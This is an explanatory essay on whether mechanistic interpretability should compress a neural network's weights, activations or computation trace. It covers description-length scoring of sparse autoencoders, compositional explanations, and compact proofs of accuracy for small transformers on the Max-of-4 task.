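# Should interpretability compress the model or the computation it performs?

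## What could an explanation of a neural network compress?

Mechanistic interpretability research tries to work out how a trained neural network arrives at its outputs. The network is a long list of numbers tuned by an optimisation process, and nobody wrote down what any of them is for. Researchers often describe their job as compression, meaning that a good explanation is much shorter than the thing it explains and still gets the behaviour about right. They disagree about what should become shorter. Some count the bits needed to write down the network, or the intermediate numbers it computes. Others count the work of running the network on every input and checking the result.

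Both views appear in *Lucius Bushnaq's Shortform*, a thread of brief posts on the forum LessWrong. Bushnaq, an interpretability researcher, criticized enumerative safety, the plan of describing every part of a network to confirm that each part looks safe. Its supporters tend to discuss a trade-off between an explanation's length and its completeness and precision. Bushnaq thought all of this was premature because he did not understand how GPT-4 could talk at all, much as a 17th-century scholar would not understand how a Toyota Corolla can move. A blueprint showing each plate and cable would be of little use to that scholar, who would first need to learn about combustion engines.

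Jason Gross, who works on interpretability and the formal verification of software, replied that this was the wrong length. For Gross, the full-length account of a network is "the program trace of running the network on every datapoint in pretrain", the record of every operation the network carries out over all its training data, rather than the list of its weights. He connects understanding with shortening that record. He also took up the car, arguing that if the scholar already knows that a small enough gap between two metal plates produces a spark, and that gasoline ignites and expands, a frame-by-frame description of the moving car would eventually convince him that such motion is possible. The remaining difficulty would be to hold the whole explanation in his head at once. Gross added that people already have the building blocks of neural networks, which are just the additions and multiplications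 of computer arithmetic.

Gross based his reply on a result in *Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability* (Gross, Agrawal and colleagues, 2024), so the reply dates from 2024 or later. Bushnaq's post discusses GPT-4, so it dates from 2023 or later. Gross made the same point to the podcaster Daniel Filan on 28 March 2025, in *Jason Gross on Compact Proofs and Interpretability* (Filan, 2025).

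Gross identified an ambiguity, though whether he is right about understanding is a hard question that the car example doesn't settle. Even for a small network, the two lengths differ by a factor of about two billion, and an explanation that shortens one can lengthen the other.

### The parts of a network

A language model receives text as a sequence of tokens, which are words or pieces of words. It turns each token into a vector (a list of numbers) and passes the vector through a series of layers. Each layer multiplies its input by matrices, applies a simple non-linear function and passes on the result. The entries of the matrices are the weights. Training sets them, and they then stay the same for every input. A forward pass is one run of the network on one input. The activations are the numbers that the intermediate layers produce during that run, and they vary with the input.

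A single activation, such as the 412th number in some layer, usually doesn't stand for one thing like "this text is in French", because single neurons tend to respond to several unrelated things. For this reason, *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (Sharkey, Chughtai and colleagues, 2025), a review that Bushnaq co-wrote, treats how to take a network apart as a research problem in its own right.

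Superposition is a popular hypothesis about why this happens. A layer with 768 activations has room for only 768 perpendicular directions, but for far more that are nearly perpendicular. A network could therefore give each of many thousands of features (properties of the input that it represents) its own direction, with a little interference between them. In Bushnaq's example, a space of fifty dimensions represents a thousand animals. Reading off "elephant" picks up noise from any other active feature, on the order of 1/√50, or about 0.14. This is tolerable as long as only a few features are active at once.

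If features are directions and few are active on any input, one can try to recover them. The usual tool is the sparse autoencoder (SAE), a small network trained to rewrite an activation vector a(x) as a sum of a few directions from a long list:

a(x) ≈ c₁(x)·f₁ + c₂(x)·f₂ + … + cₙ(x)·fₙ

The directions f₁ to fₙ make up the dictionary, and each entry in it is called a latent. The strength cᵢ(x) is zero for most latents on any given input x. The autoencoder applies a linear map that expands the activation vector to length n, sets the negative entries to zero, and applies a second linear map that returns the vector to its original length. The autoencoder is trained to make its output match its input closely, with a penalty for having many latents active. The average number of active latents per token is called L0. A typical setup might have activations of length 768, a dictionary of 24,576 latents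 and an L0 of 50.

The sum above is a separate assumption. Bushnaq points out that every feature could have its own direction without the features adding up to the activations, because different parts of a network might read the same activations differently.

### Counting bits

The description length of something is the number of bits it takes to write it down in a code that writer and reader have agreed on. A year's record of rain in a dry town takes 365 bits if each day gets one bit, for wet or dry. If it rained on only ten days, listing those days at nine bits each takes about 90 bits. The second code describes the same record in fewer bits because it suits dry towns better. A description length always depends on the choice of code.

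Kolmogorov complexity removes most of that dependence by allowing any code that a computer can follow. The complexity K(x) of an object x is the length of the shortest program that outputs x. The first billion digits of π look random but have very low complexity, because a program of a few hundred characters can print them. Switching from one programming language to another changes K(x) by at most a constant that does not depend on x. No program can compute K(x) for every x, so in practice people find a short program that outputs x and use its length as an upper bound.

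The definition does not depend on how long the program runs. A program that prints x in a second and one that takes a thousand years count the same if they have the same number of characters.

The third notion is the one that interpretability researchers use most often in practice. The minimum description length principle (MDL) is a rule for choosing between hypotheses. It tells one to prefer the hypothesis H that makes

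L(H) + L(D|H)

as small as possible, where L(H) is the length of the hypothesis and L(D|H) is the length of the data D once the reader already has H. Suppose a coin lands heads 900 times in 1,000 tosses. "The coin is fair" costs almost nothing to state, but it leaves the full 1,000 bits of tosses to write out. "Heads comes up 90% of the time" costs about ten bits to state and brings the tosses down to about 469 bits, for a total near 480. One could also take the complete sequence of tosses as the hypothesis, which leaves no data to encode and costs 1,000 bits to state. So the principle penalises a hypothesis that ignores the pattern, and it penalises rote memorisation too.

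None of these three notions settles what x or D should be when the thing to explain is a neural network.

### Four candidates

Suppose we run a language model, small by current standards, on one billion tokens of text. It has four layers, each of which outputs a vector of 768 activations per token. A standard transformer of this size has about 28 million weights, excluding its vocabulary tables.

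| What could become shorter | What the full-length version lists | Size in this example |
|---|---|---|
| The weights | every weight, once | 2.8 × 10⁷ numbers |
| The activations on each input | the vector each layer hands on, for every token | about 3 × 10¹² numbers |
| The weights used on each input | for every token, whether each weight matters | 2.8 × 10¹⁶ yes-or-no entries |
| The trace over all inputs | every multiplication and addition, for every token | about 5.6 × 10¹⁶ operations |

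The last figure comes from the rule of thumb that a forward pass takes roughly two operations per weight per token, one to multiply by the weight and one to add the product to a running total. (This ignores the work of comparing tokens with one another, which is small for short texts.) For 28 million weights and one billion tokens, that makes 5.6 × 10¹⁶ operations. At two bytes per number, storing the weights takes 56 megabytes, and storing the result of every operation would take 112 petabytes.

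Shortening the weights means finding a smaller file that encodes the same function, or nearly the same one. This could involve rounding the numbers, finding a matrix that repeats itself, or replacing a complicated matrix with a simple one. Most people would think of this first when asked to compress a network, and Gross took Bushnaq to mean the length of the weights.

Sparse autoencoders usually compress the activations. With an L0 of 50, the 768 numbers at some layer become fifty pairs, each made up of a latent's index and its strength. The reader also needs the dictionary, but only once for all the activations. This fits the two-part code, with the dictionary as H and the activations as D.

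An explanation could compress the weights used on each input without compressing the weights as a whole. A network that has learned both French grammar and the rules of chess always stores both, but on a sentence about knights and bishops the French part may make no difference to the output. Suppose one could cut the network into 10,000 parts, of which any given token needs about 100. Writing down all the parts might take as much space as writing down the original weights, or more, but following the computation on a single token would require looking at only about 100 of them. Using few weights on each input also differs from having sparse activations, because a latent can be active on only one token in a thousand even if determining whether it is active involves every weight in the layers below.

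Gross's candidate is the trace, which, unlike the list of weights, grows with the inputs. Doubling the amount of text doubles the trace, while the number of weights stays at 28 million. The inputs can be the training data, but they can also be every possible sequence of a given length. In that case, as Gross told Filan, allowing one more token multiplies the number of sequences by the size of the vocabulary. Anyone who wants to compress a trace therefore has to fix the set of inputs first.

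Whether an explanation is worth having can depend on the size of that set. For example, an explanation might take 10¹⁵ operations to establish once, and then predict the output for each token with a tenth of the operations of a forward pass. On a billion tokens, the total is about 6.6 × 10¹⁵ operations, almost nine tenths fewer than the 5.6 × 10¹⁶ needed to run the network. On a million tokens, the same explanation takes about eighteen times as many operations as running the network. The two-part code behaves the same way, since its dictionary takes a fixed number of bits and the code can save more than that only over a large number of activations. The two measures therefore have more in common than the argument on LessWrong might suggest, because both reward general statements that cover many cases, though one is in bits and the other in operations.

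### Short programs that run for a long time

The candidates often shrink together, which is probably why people conflate them. A 768-by-768 matrix holds 589,824 numbers, and applying it to a vector takes the same number of multiplications. If the matrix has rank one, meaning it is the product of a single column and a single row, then storing it takes only 1,536 numbers and applying it takes only 1,536 multiplications. Filan raised a case of this kind with Gross, asking whether he was mostly compressing the model after all, since his explanations seemed to replace big matrices with simple ones.

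Gross answered with an example in which replacing a layer compresses the network's computation but not the network itself. The new layer is much wider and trained so that only a few of its units are active on any input. It has far more weights than the original, so it makes the description of the network longer. But it requires much less computation on each input, provided that picking out the active units doesn't take as much computation as the original layer did.

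No general rule converts a saving in a program's length into a saving in its running time, or the reverse. For example, a program can test whether a number is prime by trying every smaller number as a divisor, which needs only three lines of code but takes a long time when the number is large. It could instead store a table of all the primes up to some limit, which gives the answer at once but takes up an enormous amount of space. Khuong (2014), writing about compilers, remarked that a small source file can describe billions of execution paths.

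The talk slides for *Compact Proofs* (Gross, Agrawal and colleagues, 2024) compare two programs that establish how often a tiny network correctly picks the largest of four numbers. The first takes five lines of code to run the network on every possible sequence and count the correct answers. The second takes pages of code, but it uses the fact that the network should attend to a single token to reduce the number of sequences to run from the fourth power of the vocabulary size to the third. Its source is therefore much longer than the first program's, while its trace is much shorter. Judged by source length, the five-line program is the better explanation, even though it contains no insight into the network.

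There is a wrinkle in the phrase "compressing the trace", and it matters for everything that follows from Gross's reply. A trace is a piece of data like any other, so one can ask for its Kolmogorov complexity. The answer is not very interesting. A program that contains the weights W and the text X, along with the instruction to run one on the other, prints the entire trace. Up to a small constant, then,

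K(trace) ≤ K(W) + K(X).

In the running example, the text takes up about two gigabytes, at two bytes per token, and the weights add 56 megabytes. Together they describe the 112-petabyte trace in little more than two gigabytes, before anyone has done any interpretability. If compressing the trace meant finding its shortest description, only the weights would be left to shorten, since the text is given, and Gross's proposal would become the same as the one he was rejecting.

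In *All of Jason Gross's Comments + Replies*, Gross suggests taking "proof" as the formal definition of an explanation of how a network behaves on a dataset, and says description length works well as a measure when applied to the proof. He means compact proofs, which establish a bound on a model's performance and take much less computation to check than running the model on every input. A proof whose only line is "by computation" is short but leaves the entire run to whoever checks it, so the measure has to count the steps that somebody must actually go through. Gross therefore told Filan that one should either write the proof in a first-order system, a formal language for logic in which the steps appear in full, or count the time it takes to check the proof instead of its length. Kolmogorov complexity ignores running time, so computer scientists who wanted to include it defined new measures,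 such as logical depth, the time it takes to produce an object from a shortest or nearly shortest description.

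## How do description-length methods score an explanation?

Most of the scores that interpretability researchers have proposed count bits and ignore running time. Ayonrinde, Pearce and Sharkey (2024), in *Interpretability as Compression*, made the first full proposal of this kind for sparse autoencoders. They imagine a sender who wants to transmit a network's activations to a friend. The sender passes the activations through an autoencoder, then transmits the active latents with their strengths, along with the dictionary, and the friend rebuilds the activations approximately. The description length (DL) of the explanation is the number of bits in the whole transmission:

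DL = |latents and strengths| + |dictionary|

An exact code would have a third part, the residual, to correct the reconstruction's errors. Ayonrinde and colleagues leave it out of the description length in their method, MDL-SAE. They set an error tolerance ε and prefer the autoencoder with the shortest description among those that don't exceed it. The error can be the squared distance between the original and reconstructed activations, or the amount by which the network's predictions get worse when the reconstruction replaces the original.

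They drop the dictionary's cost too, since its share of each token's cost is negligible on a large enough dataset. What remains has a simple approximate upper bound, in bits per token:

DL ≲ L0 · (B + log₂ D)

D is the number of latents in the dictionary, and B is the number of bits used to encode one latent's strength. Picking one latent out of D takes log₂ D bits, so doubling the dictionary's size adds only one bit for each active latent.

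They worked this out for layer 8 of GPT-2, a language model with 768 activations per layer. An open-source autoencoder for that layer has 25,000 latents, of which 65 are active on an average token. Each active latent takes about 21.6 bits, including 7 for its strength, for a total of 1,405 bits per token. Sending the 768 activations directly at the same precision takes 5,376 bits. They acknowledge that the comparison is a bit unfair, because the autoencoder captures only 93% of the variance in the activations.

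### Why sparsity isn't enough

Researchers usually compare autoencoders by L0 and reconstruction error. If fewer active latents were always better, the best dictionary would have a separate entry for every possible activation vector. L0 would be 1 and the reconstruction would be perfect, but the dictionary would be a lookup table, and nobody would learn anything from it. For GPT-2 on sequences of 128 tokens, with a vocabulary of 50,257, the table would need 50,257¹²⁸ entries. Each activation would take about 1,999 bits for the index and 7 for the strength, or 2,006 in total, well above the autoencoder's 1,405. (*Interpretability as Compression* gives 13,993 bits because it multiplies 1,999 by 7, whereas the formula adds them, as one of its authors explained in the comments on the forum version.) The table gives a longer description than the autoencoder by either figure, even though the calculation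 leaves out the bits needed to describe the table itself, and no dataset would be large enough to justify leaving them out.

The same pressure appears on a smaller scale in feature splitting, where a larger dictionary replaces one latent with several narrower ones. An earlier study of a language model found dozens of latents for the letter P in different contexts. Ayonrinde and colleagues analyse a toy case with two features, A and B, that are either present or absent. One dictionary has a latent for each feature, while another has three latents, for A alone, B alone and both together. Their reconstructions are identical, but the three-latent dictionary always has the lower L0.

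Suppose A and B are each present on 10% of tokens. If they are independent, splitting off a separate latent for tokens with both lowers L0 from 0.20 to 0.19 but lengthens the description from 0.938 to 0.954 bits per token. If nine tenths of the tokens with A also have B, splitting lowers L0 to 0.11 and shortens the description to about 0.60 bits per token. The extra latent therefore shortens the description only when A and B occur together often enough.

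Minimising description length can also favour a higher L0. Suppose 20% of tokens are about animals and half of those are about birds. Separate latents for "bird" and "other animal" have an L0 of 0.2 and take 0.938 bits per token. The sender could instead transmit "animal" first, and transmit "bird or not" only when "animal" is active. This raises L0 to 0.3 but shortens the description to 0.922 bits per token. The saving is small here, but a deep hierarchy would allow many such savings.

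### Independent additivity

The shortest possible code isn't what they want either. A powerful nonlinear decoder could probably compress the activations further, but the meaning of one latent would then depend on all the others. A dictionary of 25,000 latents has more than 300 million pairs, and nobody can check them all for interactions. Ayonrinde and colleagues therefore require independent additivity, which means that the explanation of several latents together is roughly the sum of their separate explanations:

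e(z₁ + z₂ + …) ≈ e(z₁) + e(z₂) + …

We add explanations in words by stringing them together, as in "big", "blue", "bouncy", "ball". A linear decoder allows explanations to be added because each latent contributes its own vector regardless of the others. Trees of latents, like the one for animals and birds, also allow this if we treat each tree as a unit. The requirement also applies to the code, where the length for a set of latents must equal the sum of their separate lengths.

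The score is the length of the shortest description within a class of codes that people chose in advance for being readable. That seems sensible, but it means some of the interpretability comes from restricting the codes rather than from compression.

### The experiments

Ayonrinde and colleagues tested the method on MNIST, a standard dataset of handwritten digits. They trained autoencoders of different widths and sparsities and compared settings that reached a mean squared error of 0.0150 on test images. They rounded the strengths to roughly 5 bits each, which changed the error by only about 0.0001, and calculated the description lengths from how often each latent took each value.

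Narrow autoencoders with many active latents had long descriptions because each one included many latent strengths. Their latents looked like fragments of digits. Very wide and sparse autoencoders had long descriptions because the indices took many bits, and their latents looked like whole digits from the training set. The autoencoder with the shortest description was between these extremes, and its latents looked like pen strokes that several digits share.

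This is encouraging, but the judgement that strokes are the best features is based on looking at pictures of them. The autoencoders also worked on the images themselves, so the method found structure in handwriting rather than explaining a network.

Fel, Jacobs and colleagues (2026), in *Structuring Sparsity*, ran a larger test on an actual network, the vision model DINOv3, and charged for more. Their dictionaries consist of blocks of b directions that switch on and off together, so an ordinary sparse autoencoder is the case b = 1. The cost of one activation vector is

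log₂ (G choose k) + L(strengths) + L(residual) + L(dictionary) / N

where k of the G blocks are active and N is the number of vectors that share the dictionary. They count the strengths and the residual only down to a level of error that ordinary uses of the model tolerate. Image classification, for instance, barely suffered when they degraded the activations until only 80% of the variance survived. At that level, with their main type of block, codes with b above 1 beat single directions at every dictionary width and sparsity they tried. The shortest codes had blocks of two to four directions.

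Much of the saving comes from listing the indices of active blocks instead of individual directions. Naming 16 active blocks out of 8,192 takes about 164 bits. If each block has three directions, naming the same 48 directions individually out of 24,576 takes about 497 bits.

There is some evidence that these blocks are also better explanations. In InceptionV1, an older image classifier, individual neurons respond to curves at particular orientations, and sparse autoencoders split the orientations into narrower ranges, each with its own latent. Fel and colleagues found a single block that is active at every orientation and represents the orientation as a position within the block. A single orientation variable is surely a better explanation than a long list of ranges.

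Description-length methods differ in how they count the dictionary. In *Structuring Sparsity*, the dictionary's contribution to the description length shrinks as N grows, while the objective in *On the Sparsity-Storage-Accuracy Tradeoff in Parsimoniously Activated Dictionary Learning* (2026) includes a penalty for every dictionary entry the code uses. Mencattini, Montagna and Locatello (2026), in *The Rate-Distortion-Polysemanticity Tradeoff in SAEs*, assume that sender and receiver already share the dictionary, so it adds nothing to the description length. They also simplify code length to the number of active latents.

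Requiring each latent to stand for a single concept can't make the best code shorter, since it only rules codes out, so they ask when it makes the code worse. In their simplest case, there are three concepts but only two latents. Replacing the latent for one concept with a latent for a pair of concepts reduces the error whenever the first concept appears more often with its partner than without it. The best dictionary then has a latent that mixes two concepts, which interpretability researchers were trying to avoid. The proofs assume perpendicular concepts that are either on or off, so the exact conditions won't apply to real networks. But in the toy case of A and B, description length also favours a latent for the combination when the two features usually occur together.

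### When several codes fit equally well

If a dictionary has more directions than the activation space has dimensions, one vector can have several codes. *Toward Identifiable Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) makes this point about sparse codes in particular, and it holds even with a fixed dictionary. Suppose the dictionary contains f₁, f₂ and a third direction f₃ that happens to equal f₂ − 3f₁. Then

f₁ + f₂ = 4f₁ + f₃

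and the same vector has two codes, both exact and both with two active latents. If somebody has labelled f₂ "mathematical symbols" and f₃ "apologies", the two codes lead to quite different accounts of what the network was representing. L0 and reconstruction error can't decide between them. In practice people use whichever code their encoder produces, although another encoder for the same dictionary might have produced the other one.

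Description length is supposed to break the tie, but the bound L0 · (B + log₂ D) gives both codes the same length. Breaking the tie requires the more careful version from the MNIST experiment, which gives common values short codewords and rare values long ones. If f₁ has strength 1 half the time it is active, that value takes 1 bit. If it has strength 4 one time in 64, that value takes 6 bits. The first code is then 5 bits shorter, provided f₂ and f₃ take the same number of bits.

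This rule will usually pick out a single code, which is better than having no rule, but it is less clear that the code is the right one. The rule selects whatever is typical of the data, and the next layer of the network receives the same vector in both cases.

### Explaining a whole network

An autoencoder describes the activations at one place in a network. *From Mechanistic to Compositional Interpretability* (Gauderis, Dooms and colleagues, 2026) applies description length to explanations of an entire model. The paper uses category theory, a branch of mathematics that studies how things compose, but most of the idea can be explained without it. A model has a wiring diagram of boxes and wires, and each box carries out a function, such as multiplying by a matrix.

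An explanation then consists of two mappings into terms that people understand. One maps the parts of the diagram to descriptions, and the other maps functions to descriptions. The two must agree, so the description of a part has to match the description of the function it computes. A label that someone gave a part without checking what it computes would fail this test.

Description-length methods score an explanation with a two-part code in which the explanation is the hypothesis and the model's function is the data. The length of the explanation measures its complexity, and the number of bits needed to correct it measures its faithfulness. Because the model's weights are available exactly, these methods set a minimum level of faithfulness and look for the least complex explanation that reaches it, rather than adding the two measures together. They also require faithfulness for each component: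 a reader must be able to reconstruct every component's function from its description to within some tolerance, which is stricter than matching the model's outputs.

To find simpler explanations, they propose compressive refinement, which rewrites the diagram as another that computes the same function, at least approximately, and takes no more bits to write down. Their example is a linear classifier with 64 inputs that scores two animals and two colours. They count 8 bits per weight and 16 bits per box or wire. As a single matrix, the classifier takes 2,096 bits. With a shared first stage that feeds an animal part and a colour part, it takes 1,824 bits. Cutting an unnecessary connection between the shared stage and the colour part reduces this to 1,744 bits and gives animals and colours separate paths.

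A shorter diagram can still be a worse explanation if its parts are harder to understand. Gauderis and colleagues therefore split complexity into representation complexity, the bits needed to write down the diagram and its functions, and interpretation complexity, the cost of connecting those functions to human concepts. A refinement gives an explanation at least as short overall exactly when

decrease in representation complexity ≥ increase in interpretation complexity.

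Counting bits gives the left side, as in the example. The right side depends on the person. The paper offers no direct way to measure it, but recommends choosing a code that gives shorter lengths to structures people find easier to interpret, such as sparse or hierarchical ones. If the code ranks models in the same order as people would, every compressive refinement improves the explanation. But this comes close to assuming the conclusion, because somebody would still have to show that a particular code ranks models the way people do.

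The framework also deliberately leaves out running time. The logician Robert Kowalski described an algorithm as logic plus control, where the logic determines what a program means and the programmer can change the control to make it run faster. Gauderis and colleagues borrow this division, but they change the wiring to make a model easier to understand, not faster. They admit that standard complexity "assumes unbounded computational capacity, poorly modelling humans". People can't work out every consequence of a short description at once, as a reader with unlimited computing power could.

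The worked example doesn't show how much this matters, because the computation shrinks along with the description. Each weight in the classifier is used in one multiplication per input, so the three versions need 256, 208 and 200 multiplications.

### The length of a network as a program

Counting 8 bits per weight measures a network's description length crudely, because it misses any pattern among the weights. In *Bridging Kolmogorov Complexity and Deep Learning*, Shaw, Cohan and colleagues (2025) looked for a measure closer to the Kolmogorov complexity of the function the network computes. They wanted to train better networks rather than explain existing ones, but they also had to choose a code. A code for weights is equivalent to a probability distribution over them, in which weights of probability p take −log₂ p bits. A poorly chosen distribution gives long descriptions to simple functions.

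They proved that transformers have asymptotically optimal codes. With such a code, the shortest total description of the data is at most a constant longer than the shortest one any program can give within set limits on time and memory. In the proof, most of the transformer's weights act as an interpreter for a general-purpose computer, and a string of learned tokens in front of the input holds the program. A network running a program of |z| bits therefore takes |z| bits plus a constant to describe. The constant doesn't depend on the data, but it could be large compared with any particular dataset, so the theorem doesn't provide a good measure for a particular network.

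For more ordinary codes, the bound is |z| + log R_s, where R_s is the available memory, if the code rounds the weights, fits the length of the token string to the program and uses the same weights in every layer. Without the rounding and the fitted length, the bound grows in proportion to the memory, and without shared layers it also grows with the number of steps the network can take. So the length of a plain list of weights can depend much more on the size of the machine than on the complexity of the function.

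Sharing weights between layers also shows that these lengths are a poor measure of computation. A network that applies one layer a thousand times takes hardly more bits to describe than one that applies it ten times, but its forward pass takes a hundred times as many operations.

The experiment used the parity task, which is to decide whether a string contains an odd number of 1s. A hand-built transformer took about 870 bits to describe and answered correctly even on strings longer than those in the training data. A second transformer, trained from a random starting point with description length as part of its training objective, fitted the training data perfectly, but it took about 2.8 million bits to describe and got only 60.4% of the longer strings right.

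Training didn't find the short, 870-bit solution, although it existed. A short program for a task therefore isn't necessarily a good explanation of a network trained on that task. The 870-bit solution would wrongly describe the trained network, which fails on about two in five of the longer strings.

### What a code for activations leaves out

In the MDL-SAE story, the sender must run the network up to the chosen layer, and then the encoder, before there is anything to transmit. The description length leaves out both steps because it counts only the latents and the dictionary, which are all the friend receiving the message needs. A better dictionary shortens the message but doesn't reduce the work of producing the activations.

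The score also captures little of what the network does after the layer being explained. Two networks could produce identical activations at layer 8 and then use them in completely different ways, yet every dictionary would score the same on both if the tolerance were based on squared distance. Basing the tolerance on the network's predictions partly accounts for the later layers, because it reflects which errors in the activations have little effect on the output, but it doesn't describe what those layers do.

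In January 2025, researchers at the AI safety organisation Apollo Research made a broader argument in *Activation space interpretability may be doomed*. They think methods that break down each layer's activations separately are likely to find features that explain the activations' statistics, rather than the features the model uses in its computations.

In Bushnaq's example, a network represents a thousand animals in a fifty-dimensional space. Suppose the dimensions stand for attributes such as size and furriness. Describing an elephant by its fifty attribute values, at 7 bits each, takes 350 bits. Describing it as one latent out of a thousand, with a strength, takes about 17 bits, so description length strongly favours a dictionary of animals. But suppose part of the network computes whether something would fit through a door. That part needs only the size, which is a single direction in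 the space. In the dictionary of animals, its one connection to size becomes a thousand small ones, one for each animal. A dictionary of attributes would make this part look simple, but it would make another part, which stores facts about particular animals, look complicated. The activations alone don't determine which description suits which part.

A short code for activations may still be useful, because the network's computations produced those activations and their statistics probably carry some information about what it computes. In the discussion of *Activation space interpretability may be doomed*, one of its authors agreed that the argument wasn't conclusive. But the central complaint seems right. The case for MDL-SAEs rests on how well they describe activations, which is evidence about what a network represents, not directly about how it computes. *Weights Read and Write Features*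 (2026) draws the same distinction, and proposes learning the features together with the parts of the weights that read and write them. Even perfect dictionaries for layers 8 and 9 wouldn't show how the network gets from one to the other, and a rule for that step would have a running time as well as a length.

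## How can an explanation shorten the computation?

Compact proofs put a price on that running time. The theorem that Gross and colleagues prove about a network has the form

E[f] ≥ b

where f is the network's score on one input, E[f] is the average score over a stated distribution of inputs, and b is the bound. In their experiments every input is equally likely, and f is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one, so E[f] is simply the accuracy. The same template works for other scores and distributions. Somebody who worried about a few dangerous inputs could give those inputs most of the weight.

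The proof uses a program C and a mathematical argument Q. C takes a network's weights and returns a number, and Q shows that this number is never above the network's true average score, whatever the weights. Running C on a particular network gives b, and the proof consists of Q and the full record of that run. The same Q covers every network of the same design.

The length of the proof is the number of additions and multiplications needed to run C. Gross and colleagues leave Q out of this count because any reasonable argument would be much shorter than the list of weights. That may not hold for the tiny networks in their experiments, where Q fills many pages of appendices, but Q is still short compared with a run of several million operations. Tightness is b divided by the true accuracy. If a network is right 90% of the time and C gives a bound b of 60%, the tightness is two thirds.

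There are two trivial ways to prove a lower bound on a network's accuracy. A program that always returns zero takes almost no computation, but its bound is vacuous, meaning that it proves nothing about the network. A program that runs the network on every input finds the exact accuracy but takes an enormous amount of computation. Gross told Filan that one can move between these extremes in a straight line without understanding anything, because running the network on half the inputs proves about half the accuracy. An explanation has to prove a higher bound than this with the same amount of computation.

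### The largest of four numbers

The test case is Max-of-4, the task of picking the largest of four numbers. Each number is a whole number from 0 to 63, so there are 64⁴ possible inputs, or about 16.8 million. Gross and colleagues trained 151 networks from different random starting points, each on fewer than 2.5% of the inputs. The networks averaged 99.92% accuracy over all possible inputs. Each is a very simple transformer, with one layer, one attention head and vectors of 32 numbers.

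The network turns each of the four numbers into a vector. The attention head, working from the last position, gives every position a score and converts the scores into weights that add up to 1. It then takes a weighted average of the information from the four positions and turns this into 64 output scores, one for each possible answer. The network's answer is the one with the highest score. A direct path also carries the last number's vector to the output, but it has little effect.

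The explanation is that the head attends to the largest number and copies it. A 64-by-64 matrix gives the attention score for each combination of last number and attended number. Its largest singular value, which measures the size of its main rank-one piece, is about 620 times the second largest, so the matrix is very nearly rank one. The main piece hardly depends on the last number, but it rises by about 1.24 each time the attended number increases by one. A number therefore receives about 3.4 times as much attention as the number just below it. A second matrix turns the attended number into output scores, and for numbers above 6 or so the highest score goes to the number itself. Copying is unreliable only when all four numbers are very small, which happens for about one input in 7,000.

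### Removing cases

Gross told Filan that attention to a single position is enough for the biggest saving, and that C can treat everything else as error.

Take the input 12, 30, 50, 7. The 12 and the 30 can only do harm, by drawing attention away from the 50 and raising the scores of wrong answers. A mixture of the two does no more harm than the worse of them would do alone. So if the network answers correctly when both positions hold 12, and again when both hold 30, it must also answer correctly on the original input. (The real theorem is fussier, because the attention weights depend on one another and on the order of the numbers, so C has to assume the worst order.)

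C can therefore test each filler number separately instead of testing every combination. When the largest number is 50, the last number is 7 and two other positions need filling, there are fifty possible fillers. If the network passes all fifty tests, C can count 3 × 50² = 7,500 inputs as correct, because the 50 can be in any of the first three positions and each filler can be any of the fifty numbers. Over the whole task, about 179,000 tests replace 16.8 million runs. Each test also takes little computation, since C multiplies the network's matrices together once and then looks up the entries. Gross and colleagues call this the cubic proof because the number of tests grows with the cube of the vocabulary size. It proves an accuracy of 95.31% on average.

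To do better than the cube, C can't go through every combination of largest number, last number and filler. According to the rest of the explanation, attention falls off so quickly that it hardly matters which filler appears, as long as it is well below the largest number. C therefore groups all fillers that are at least a certain gap below the largest number, usually between 1 and 5, and uses the worst case for the whole group. It counts inputs with a filler inside the gap as wrong, which loses about 6.9% of all inputs.

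C loses much more by bounding different parts of the network separately. Suppose one part does the most harm when the largest number is 20 and another when it is 60. No input has both as its largest number, but C still adds the two harms. Gross and colleagues reduce this loss by moving the average of one quantity into the other before taking the worst cases. The resulting sub-cubic proof guarantees 70.2%, against 34.9% without this step.

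### What the proofs cost

Gross and colleagues tried 102 strategies: running the network on every input, the cubic proof, and 100 variants of the sub-cubic proof. The table gives averages for five of these strategies over the 151 networks, with counts rounded to powers of two.

| Proof | Operations | Accuracy proved | Unexplained dimensions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Run every input | 2⁴⁷ | 0.9992 | 2³⁰ |
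| Cubic | 2²⁵ | 0.9531 | 2¹⁴ |
| Sub-cubic | 2²¹ | 0.702 | 2¹³ |
| Sub-cubic, low-rank attention | 2²² | 0.675 | 2¹² |
| Sub-cubic, quadratic attention and direct path | 2²¹ | 0.283 | 2¹³ |

On these figures, the cubic proof is about four million times shorter than running every input, and it loses less than five percentage points. The 2⁴⁷ figure looks high, though. At two operations per weight per token, one run of this network takes about 66,560 operations, or about 2⁴⁰ for all the inputs. With that total, the cubic proof would still be more than 30,000 times shorter.

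The proof in the last row of the table guarantees an accuracy of only 28.3% for a network that is almost always right, but that is far more than we could prove by running the network with the same amount of computation. With 2²¹ operations, we could run it on only about 32 inputs, which would prove an accuracy of about 0.0002%.

The last row is harder to defend against the plain sub-cubic proof, which takes about as many operations and proves 70.2%. The later variants avoid multiplying out the attention matrix or the direct path, so the number of operations for those parts grows more slowly as the network gets larger, but the saving doesn't show at this size. C also still has to multiply out the copying matrix in every variant, so the total grows at the same rate as before.

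The method saves much more computation when the inputs are longer. Gross and colleagues trained another 604 networks on other versions of the task, up to Max-of-20. Running a network on every Max-of-20 input would take about 2¹⁴⁸ operations, which is infeasible. The cubic proof takes about 2²⁹, finishes in under two minutes and guarantees at least 88.4% accuracy. At the same width, the network for twenty numbers has only 512 more weights than the one for four, because it needs vectors for sixteen more positions. The description of the network therefore barely changes, while the full trace grows by a factor of 2¹⁰¹ and the cubic proof by a factor of about sixteen.

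### How much understanding does a proof use?

Gross and colleagues also wanted to measure how much understanding goes into a proof. Their measure, unexplained dimensionality, counts the quantities that someone would still have to observe to describe the network's behaviour fully, assuming the explanation's structure is right. They divide the computation into parts the explanation describes and parts it leaves as black boxes. A black box that returns two numbers for each of 64 possible inputs adds 128 to the count.

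Running every input treats the network as one black box, with 64⁴ inputs and 64 output scores for each, so it leaves 64⁵ = 2³⁰ dimensions unexplained. The cubic proof divides the network into five tables, three with 64 × 64 entries and two with 64 × 4, for a total of 12,800 entries. This agrees with the 2¹⁴ in the table above.

Across the 102 strategies, shorter proofs tend to leave fewer dimensions unexplained. Gross and colleagues call the correlation suggestive and take it as support for the idea that short proofs require understanding. Much of it seems to be built into the method. C has to go through a black box entry by entry, so every unexplained dimension lengthens the proof, which is why running the model on every input gives both a long proof and many unexplained dimensions. The correlation isn't entirely guaranteed, because C could also do a lot of work on a few unexplained numbers.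 Among the short proofs there isn't much of a pattern. Low-rank attention leaves half as many dimensions unexplained as the plain sub-cubic proof but takes about twice as many operations.

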